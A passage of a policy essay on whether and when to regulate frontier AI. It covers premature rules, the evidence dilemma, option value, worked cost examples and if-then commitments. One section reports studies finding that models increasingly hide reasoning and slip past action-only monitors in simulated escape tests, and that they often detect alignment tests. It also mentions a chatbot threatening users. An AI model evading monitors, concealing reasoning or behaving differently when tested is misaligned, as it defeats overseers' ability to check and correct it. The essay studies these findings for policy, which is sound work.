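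The subject is less neglected than it was. The New York Times reports that the British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money. Major conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. But some research, such as work on controlling untrustworthy models, still has few people working on it. The American government's equivalent institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, while AI super PACs spent $79 million on that year's congressional races.

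The formula also leaves out political opportunity. The British groups that petitioned ministers before 2023 had little success, even though they had little competition. If ten times as many people now work on AI policy but a good proposal is ten times as likely to become law, each person has about as much effect as before. Passing legislation may also require a minimum number of people, because a lone expert can't draft a bill, answer the industry's lawyers and organise a coalition. Neglect is a weaker reason to join the field in 2026 than it was ten years ago, but the chance to influence the bills now before Congress may be a better reason.

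### When campaigning backfires

More effort is not always better, because warning people about a powerful technology also tells them how powerful it is. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the activists who most feared AI have so far only accelerated it. There is evidence for this. DeepMind's founders met an important early investor through a conference that MIRI's predecessor organised. Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company then founded Anthropic, which now helps set the pace of AI development.

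Szilárd's career was similarly ironic. In 1939, the year he began asking physicists to keep fission secret, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb and to suggest that America work on one, according to AI Impacts. Germany never came close to building a bomb. The United States built one, though a 1941 British report probably did more than the letter to make it a priority.

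Claims that campaigning did harm should be tested in the same way as claims that it succeeded, by asking what would have happened without it. Google and other companies were already investing heavily in neural networks before OpenAI existed, so without founders worried about AI risk, the race might have started a few years later or been led by people who cared less about safety. A delay of a few years could still have been valuable. The objection that safety efforts did harm is strongest against funding or founding an AI company in the name of safety, and weakest against campaigning for a law that slows all companies equally.

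Campaigns can also provoke opposition. The fight over SB 1047 helped convince investors that they needed a political operation, and Leading the Future launched less than a year after the veto. A moderate bill is harder to pass once an industry has organised to stop it. But when the industry spent millions of dollars against Bores, a state legislator, it made him and his AI law national news.

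## Whether it is premature to act before the technology is understood

A campaign for regulation can also succeed too soon. If legislators write rules for a technology that nobody understands yet, the rules may do little good and last a long time. Many people who accept that advanced AI may eventually need special rules think it doesn't need them yet.

### The case for waiting

Lawmakers who don't know how a technology will develop have to guess where the danger lies, and they will often guess wrong. Even a mistaken rule costs money to obey, which favours large companies over start-ups. Those companies then have a reason to defend the rule, as do the officials who enforce it and the consultants who help people comply, so it may be hard to undo. A legislature that waits can still act later, and existing law applies in the meantime.

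The best-known holder of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. In the same interview, reposted by Today in the Markets, he called debate about existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* also quotes him accusing companies that asked for rules of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Meta had its own interest in avoiding strict rules, which might have stopped it from continuing to publish its models' weights.

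LeCun has since left Meta to found his own company, and his view has barely changed. In October 2026, he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. That month he told an audience in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. So he accepts some safety standards but objects to slowing research for fear of machines that don't exist.

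The history of aviation doesn't support LeCun's comparison very well. In 1926, a year after the date he chose, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. Passenger jets did not enter service until 1952. Detailed rules for jet engines would have been useless in 1926, but the general system of licences, certificates and investigations was still useful when jets arrived.

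Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more measurement can't show whether a war is coming.

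Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can multiply the chance by the damage and act on the result. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. And they worry that laws will set risk categories too early. A law might class all insurance software as "high-risk", even though software that reads a scanned form is far less risky than software that decides a claim.

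The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell, takes them to mean that safety laws aimed at human-level AI would now solve the wrong problems. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have thought usefully about an industrial world, but not about computers. Ohm adds that the burden of proof should fall on those who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology.

A third group wants better evidence before governments do anything new. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several of its members in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence that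 advanced models could cause mass casualties.

LeCun would wait for a new kind of machine before acting, and Casado would wait for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor would now require companies to disclose more, report failures and protect whistleblowers, because they think these measures are useful whoever turns out to be right, but they oppose licences for powerful models and bans on publishing weights.

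### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know what the technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes and traffic did to cities, they had rebuilt the cities around cars.

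Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct, although people often cite the dilemma as if the only choice were between acting blindly and acting too late. He advised decision-makers to assume that they will make mistakes, look for them, keep the consequences small and keep alternatives available. He distrusted technologies that come in huge, expensive units and take years to build, because nobody can learn from them quickly or afford to abandon them.

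Collingridge's advice to favor decisions that are easy to correct applies to laws as well as machines. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA were easy to correct because the NIH could relax them without going to Congress. The European Commission can likewise change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new law. But publishing a powerful model's weights is very hard to correct, because nobody can recall the copies. His advice is therefore a reason to be wary of both a rigid AI statute and an irreversible release. It also depends on people surviving their mistakes, and they might not survive the worst AI risks.

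The "pacing problem" is the related worry that law falls ever further behind technology. The writer Larry Downes put it this way in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of the gap. From the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the first duties for frontier developers in August 2025 took 52 months. If companies replace their best models every six months, that is

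52 / 6 ≈ 8.7,

or almost nine generations of models.

Adam Thierer, who thinks existing law can handle most of AI's problems, regards the Collingridge dilemma as the pacing problem restated with a bias towards early control. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the pacing problem that governments should invest in resilience. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether or not anybody predicted which model the attacker would use. The pacing problem is a good argument for keeping the details of today's models out of statutes, but it hardly supports waiting, because a slow legislature has to start earlier than a fast one to finish at the same time.

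### Knowing how something works and knowing what it does

"Understanding" a technology can mean knowing how it works inside or knowing what it does. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network arrives at its answers. The history of medicine suggests that regulators can often do their job without knowing how a technology works inside.

During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston gave people a mild infection by putting material from smallpox sores into small cuts. About 2% of his patients died, compared with about 14% of people who caught the disease naturally. In 1796 Edward Jenner found that cowpox, a much milder disease, also protected people from smallpox. Bavaria made vaccination compulsory in 1807, and England did so for infants in 1853. Scientists did not discover viruses until the 1890s. Many doctors in Jenner's day blamed epidemics on bad air,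 but they could still compare how many people died with and without protection.

Modern drug trials are a more rigorous way of counting. In 1948, before anyone knew how the antibiotic streptomycin killed bacteria, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of it in 107 patients with severe tuberculosis. The researchers randomly assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of those given bed rest alone.

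American law still doesn't require a company to explain how its drug works. In 1998 the FDA approved even thalidomide, for a painful complication of leprosy, 12 years before scientists identified the protein through which it damages unborn babies. The FDA could control the danger because it knew who was at risk, and it imposed strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking the drug.

Ignorance of a model's inner workings is not in itself a reason to delay rules. Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987 before they knew what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Better understanding also doesn't guarantee a good law. The Franklin Institute had disproved several theories about steamboat boilers by the time Congress passed its Act of 1838, but the Act was still ineffective.

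Ignorance of what a model does is a more serious problem, and testing removes only some of it. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a regulator therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

If people used the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if the model is helping someone with a biological weapon.

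The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Drug trials come fairly close, but tests of language models may not, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

### Rules that came too early

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, is the standard example of a premature rule. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front.

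The Locomotives Act made some sense in 1865, when the vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. But it covered every vehicle powered by anything other than animals. When Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, British law treated light cars like his the same way as steam engines weighing many tons. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. By then France and Germany led the new industry, though the Act was only one reason.

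American controls on encryption are a more recent case. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, wanted a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and presidential decisions later reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the deliberately weak codes that companies had built for export outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

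Europe's rules on genetically modified crops are harder to judge. The first came in 1990, before farmers grew such crops commercially, and from 1998 the European Union approved no new ones for almost six years. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize. Critics say Europe gave up a useful technology for nothing. In 2016 a large review by the US National Academies found no evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods.

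Defenders of the rules can cite the same review, which found no sign that the crops had made American yields grow faster and described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem. Many European shoppers also didn't want the crops, and a rich continent could afford to do without them. Part of the disagreement is over whether the rules were meant only to protect health or also to respect what people wanted to eat.

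The rules' effect on gene editing is easier to criticise. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that a 2001 law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing tools, although some of these plants could have arisen by ordinary breeding. Negotiators did not agree to exempt many such plants until December 2025.

The Red Flag Act and the European crop law had the same fault. Legislators defined a broad category by how a vehicle moved or how a crop was produced, and later inventions fell into it without sharing the original danger. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation could have a similar problem, because new methods may produce dangerous abilities with less computation or harmless models with more. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting a regulator revise the threshold.

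Such examples can't show how often early rules fail, because people are more likely to remember the rules that look silly now. Many know that a man with a red flag once had to walk ahead of early motor vehicles, but few remember the Air Commerce Act.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's International AI Safety Report describes an evidence dilemma. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may have no time to prepare if a dangerous ability appears suddenly.

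In environmental law, the Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This is milder than the version of the precautionary principle that critics usually attack, which bans a new technology until its makers prove it harmless. But it doesn't settle whether to act before a technology is understood, because people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

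Casper and colleagues argue that demands for more evidence have often served to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain "to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from the 2024 letter against SB 1047, with the subjects blacked out, and ask readers to match each passage to its subject.

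The resemblance is striking but proves less than it seems to. By 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to deaths, while nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe. People with something to sell can demand more evidence dishonestly, but the demand can also be reasonable. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against grouping together everyone who asks for more evidence.

They are more convincing about why the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth. Industry also pays for much of the research. Of the 17 scholars who called in 2024 for AI policy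 based on science and evidence, five had corporate ties that their article did not list.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

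They list 15 goals of the second kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their frontier models. Developers would also document:

- what each model is for, and basic facts such as its size;
- their own assessment of its risks, and an independent one;
- their plans for reducing those risks;
- how people use the model after release, and with what effects;
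- their security measures, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down.

The public would see an edited version of these documents, and courts could compare them with other developers' documents. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and quick reporting of serious incidents.

Companies have a reason not to document possible defects in their products. An engineer's email about a defect can become evidence against the company in court, so lawyers advise staff to be careful about what they put in writing. The threat of lawsuits can therefore reduce the evidence available to everyone else, unless a law makes all companies keep the same records.

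Casper and colleagues then checked how many of the goals seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
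| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Having an AI institute was the only goal that the United States, Canada and Britain had all met. None of the seven let courts compare developers' documents. The American position has since improved, because California's SB 53 made several of the goals law in that state.

That law grew out of an argument about evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group he then appointed (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts as evidence predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to break a system, as well as harms that have already happened. The group argues that early choices can set a technology's course for decades, as they did with the internet. It also recommends rules that generate evidence,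 including reports of harm after a model's release, and thresholds that officials can revise or replace.

Five of the California report's contributors had signed the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised. Narayanan, another signatory, recommends "evidence-seeking policies" in his work with Kapoor. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first.

Critics reply that a low standard of evidence also does harm. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that a rule against a harm nobody has yet seen needs a stronger justification than other rules. Restrictions on AI companies burden a tool's makers and honest users rather than the people who misuse it. If a government restricts models that find security flaws, hospitals and power companies may lose a means of defence while determined attackers train models of their own. Officials can also abuse a low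 standard. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Fable and Mythos off the market on evidence it has never published.

These objections apply mainly to substantive rules, but process rules have drawbacks too. Casper and colleagues dismiss the danger of unnecessary paperwork too quickly. Companies may learn to produce documents that satisfy a regulator but contain no useful information, and writing them all would be a real burden for a start-up. California limits that burden by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

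Another objection is that rules that only require information will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were needed, and that a democracy shouldn't avoid learning things. This is a good answer if officials read the evidence honestly.

### Does waiting bring understanding?

People who favour waiting assume that more will be known later, and in some ways more already is. By December 2025 the British government had spent two years testing leading models, and officials had far more evidence than in 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) summarises the results of these tests, which covered hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the strength of companies' safeguards.

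But time spent studying AI doesn't always produce knowledge of its risks. By July 2026, 31 American states had set up committees on AI, and 18 of them had published reports. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that the reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and that their discussion of risks was often brief and vague.

A more serious difficulty is that models are becoming harder to observe. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read this text and stop the model if it seems to be planning something harmful. In May 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study based on research papers and interviews with 25 experts. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, reports that existing oversight methods mostly worked but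 relied on features that future models might not have. The institute identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely measured it.

In December the institute reported its findings from testing new models since then. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of cases,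 a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

This last result weakens the comparison with drug trials. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is poorer evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which links the change to the ordinary process of improving models. Models that predict text more accurately can reason more without writing it down, and later stages of training can make them better at controlling what they do write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent.

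Oversight may still succeed. The institute's experts disagreed about whether companies will adopt models that reason without writing any of it down, and about whether watching a model's actions could be enough to prevent harm. Researchers may also learn to read a model's internal activity well enough to do without its written reasoning. In December, the institute thought that no other method could yet fully replace reading that written reasoning.

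The findings undermine the comparison with asteroid YR4. Astronomers could wait because they learned more about the same asteroid each night, and measuring it did no harm. AI researchers have a new system to study every few months, and someone may have to build a more powerful system before anyone can learn whether it is dangerous.

Written reasoning also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. It exists because of how companies currently design and train their models, and they can still preserve it. If they switch to models whose reasoning people can't read and build products around them, going back will be expensive. Yet a law requiring every model to reason in readable text could become another Red Flag Act if researchers found a better way to check what models are doing. A law requiring companies to measure how well monitors can detect misbehavior in each new model, and to publish the results,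 would be easier to correct. Regulators could also use the results to tell whether they were losing the ability to monitor the technology while they waited to understand it.

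## When waiting pays and when it does not

A government that postpones a rule until it understands a technology accepts some risk of harm in the meantime. In return, it expects to learn enough to write a better rule, or to find that it doesn't need one. Economists worked out when such a delay is worth the risk long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will later value it untouched. Flooding a valley to build a dam can't be undone, so an owner who waits can still choose either option later.

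Suppose a dam is worth 80 units, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 20 or 120, with equal chances. The valley is worth 70 on average, so building today gains 10. An owner who waits to find out will build only if the valley is worth 20, which gains 60, and will otherwise leave it alone. Waiting therefore gains

0.5 × 60 = 30,

or 20 more than building at once, minus whatever the owner loses by getting the dam later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this extra amount quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the delay brings no information, it is worth nothing.

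Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. It favours withholding a powerful model's weights, which nobody can take back once they are released, and delaying a law that Congress would never repeal. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when it makes companies buy equipment that has only one use. So even if one of the two mistakes would be permanent, one still has to compare how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

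### A worked example

Imagine a government that can regulate a technology now or wait until it knows whether the technology is dangerous. The figures below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the technology is dangerous | 0.1 |
| *p* | Chance, if it is dangerous, that irreversible harm comes before a late rule takes hold | To be found |
| *L* | Loss if that harm happens | 500 |
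| *C* | Cost of an early rule while people are still learning | 3 |
| *s* | Chance that the early rule survives after the technology proves safe | 0.5 |
| *D* | Cost of the rule if it survives | 10 |

Waiting has an expected cost of *q* × *p* × *L*. Acting early costs *C* for certain, plus *D* if the technology proves safe and the rule survives anyway. Acting early is therefore better when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *D*.

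With these figures the right side is 3 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 10) = 7.5 and the left side is 50 × *p*. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.15, so the government should act early if there is more than a 15% chance that the harm would arrive before a late rule.

Here is how that break-even point moves when *q* and *s* change:

| Chance the technology is dangerous | Rule survives 10% of the time | Rule survives 50% of the time | Rule always survives |
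|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 79% | Never worth acting early |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 7% |

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 2% should usually wait, while someone who puts it at 30% should act even if a late rule would probably come in time. These two people could agree about everything else in the example. The columns matter less than the rows, but legislators can influence the columns by making a rule easier to remove.

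The example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the early rule always prevents the harm. If it worked only half the time, the break-even point would double to 30%. The second is that the government eventually regulates a dangerous technology whether or not it waits, so the cost of regulating it cancels out. In practice, an industry that has had years to grow may be strong enough to block the late rule, which would make waiting worse than the formula implies. The government in the example also learns at no cost whether the technology is dangerous, whereas the British institute found that new AI models were getting harder to monitor.

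*L* is also a problem, because raising it from 500 to 5,000 would lower the break-even point to 1.5%, and anyone who counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss could justify almost any rule. This is a good reason to share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of such calculations. The formula can't give a government the probabilities, but it does show which ones two people would have to settle before they could agree.

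### How late a late rule would be

The chance *p* depends partly on lead time. The main parts of the SAFE AI draft would start 18 months after it became law, and Congress may need a long time to pass it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators' talks on AI safety had stalled by late September 2026, when it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published only an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), one of the sponsors, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking advice on the text. The draft followed on 2 December.

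Getting from lead time to *p* takes one more guess. Let *h* be the yearly chance of irreversible harm if the technology is dangerous and nobody regulates it. If the rule takes hold *T* years after a clear warning, then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

| Time from the warning to the rule | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months (SAFE AI draft, passed at once) | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 27 months (the same draft, after nine months in Congress) | 4% | 11% | 21% |
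| 52 months (the pace of the EU's AI Act) | 8% | 20% | 37% |

Congress needed about nine months to act after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, with a bill already waiting. In the worked example, the government should act early when *p* is above 15%. It can wait even at the European pace if *h* is 2%, but nine months of debate is too long if *h* is 10%.

Nobody has measured *h*, and it is unlikely to stay constant while models keep improving. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the draft's 18 months that would be

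14 × 1.5 = 21 points.

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. If the trend continued, the best models would improve by about the same 20 points between the day Congress passed the rules and the day they took effect. Adding nine months in Congress would widen the gap to about 32 points. The index measures general ability, not danger, so it can't give a value for *h*. But it suggests that any test legislators describe in detail will probably be out of date before companies have to take it.

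The early rule has a lead time too, of 18 months. Any harm in that period would happen whether Congress acted or waited, so it shouldn't count in favour of acting early. For someone with Christiano's timetable, that removes most of the case for the draft, apart from its emergency powers. For someone who expects the danger in the late 2030s, the delay is minor.

### Adopting a technology slowly

A government can slow the adoption of a technology without banning it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be open to dangerous misuse.

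In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. A disaster does more damage the more widely the new technology is used, because some sectors can't easily switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Faster improvement brings bigger benefits, but it also makes a disaster worse. When they first circulated the paper in 2023, their summary stated this result without the condition that the damage be large, which excludes most everyday uses of AI.

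Companies that don't pay for all the damage a technology causes will adopt it too quickly, for the same reason they spend too little on safety. A uniform tax on its use would help but generally not be enough, because some sectors are riskier than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a tentative recommendation to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

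The economist Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, challenged the case for delay in a separate 2024 paper about learning and AI adoption. He argued that regulators may be able to discover harms only by watching people use the technology. If so, slowing adoption also slows learning, and it can be better to speed adoption up, particularly if people can later stop using the technology. In another model, of researchers choosing between two lines of research that might prove harmful, Gans found that liability and other measures taken after the fact often work better than restrictions imposed in advance. But the best approach in that model depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits, and liability works least well against the largest disasters.

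*The A.I. Dilemma*, by Stanford economist Charles Jones, models a case in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Under one standard assumption about how much people value being richer, they should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each extra dollar loses its value more quickly as people get richer, they should stop after less than five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Learning plays no part in either answer, and they differ only because of an assumption about preferences, which few legislators have discussed.

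Gans's objection about learning is the most useful of these for policy, because whether it holds depends on the type of harm, and people can often tell which type they are dealing with. Millions of people ask chatbots for medical advice, so doctors and families find out when the advice is bad, but nobody should learn about engineered pandemics through widespread use. Any model of adoption also misses some of the danger from frontier AI, because that danger comes before adoption. The AI systems that attacked outside targets in the summer of 2026 included models still in testing, and a tax on customers would not have affected those tests.

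### Rules that postpone the expensive part

Legislators can also write a rule that places little burden on developers until there is evidence of danger. In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a specified warning sign appears. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, its developer must stop releasing it until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about whether models will ever have that ability can still agree on the rule.

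Such a rule could be worth having even if the test for danger is unreliable. Suppose it costs only 1 unit while people are learning and nothing if the technology proves safe, but the test misses half of all dangerous models. With the other figures from the worked example, the government should adopt it if

0.1 × 0.5 × *p* × 500 > 1,

which means if *p* is above 4%, compared with 15% for the ordinary rule.

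Anthropic's promise to pause was such a voluntary commitment, and its ambiguous biological tests showed how the "if" can fail. A law can fail in a similar way if its trigger is too demanding. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

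The word "imminent" is a problem because by the time anyone can prove that a catastrophe is about to happen, a thief may already have the weights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that passing it could use up Congress's willingness to regulate AI. Anthropic has a fair reason to want a written standard, since the government took its models off the market in June without publishing one. But a standard could limit officials' discretion without requiring them to wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

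A sunset clause addresses a different worry, that a bad rule will never go away. The law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, which reduces *s*. In the worked example, cutting *s* from 50% to 10% lowers the break-even point from 15% to about 8%. Roll Call reported that the draft federal bill Representative Trahan helped publish in June 2026 would have ended the powers of the American government's AI testing centre three years after the bill became law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed by then, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

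Legislators have to choose an expiry date years before they know what the evidence will be. Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, while researchers still disagreed about whether it had saved lives. But in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. A sunset clause can therefore remove a rule that people still need or fail to remove one that they don't. For AI, losing a needed rule is the more worrying mistake, because three years of improvement could make models far more dangerous than they were when the law began. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an independent review a year before the expiry date, so that it would have recent evidence when it voted.

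Governments can also start with reporting duties and add limits later. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would put heavier duties on larger companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it has three levels:

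| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also a published safety plan, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

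Only about five companies would be in the top group. An earlier draft used revenue alone, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations to the government.

Requiring reports limits the damage from a mistake, because a government that has asked for too much paperwork can drop the requirement without having blocked a useful technology. But reports don't prevent harm by themselves. If officials collect them for two years and only then begin to draft limits, they still face the full delay before those limits take effect. Reporting duties work better with an if-then rule, under which certain findings automatically lead to a safety requirement or a halt.

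Governments also need staff who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should work hard now to preserve their ability to regulate transformative AI well later, even before settling what the rules should be. They assume such AI is possible, so their argument won't persuade people who reject that. For those who accept it, hiring experts and building secure testing facilities are sensible early steps, because both take years and neither commits a government to a particular rule. Both would still be useful if the danger turned out to be small, since the same staff could test AI for hospitals or the tax authority. Britain's institute has expertise but still can't stop a release, and the risk is that a government will treat such an office as a substitute for deciding on rules.

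### What to do early and what to leave until later

People who work on these problems also have to decide when to do the work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when a given amount of work does the most good, and considered five effects.

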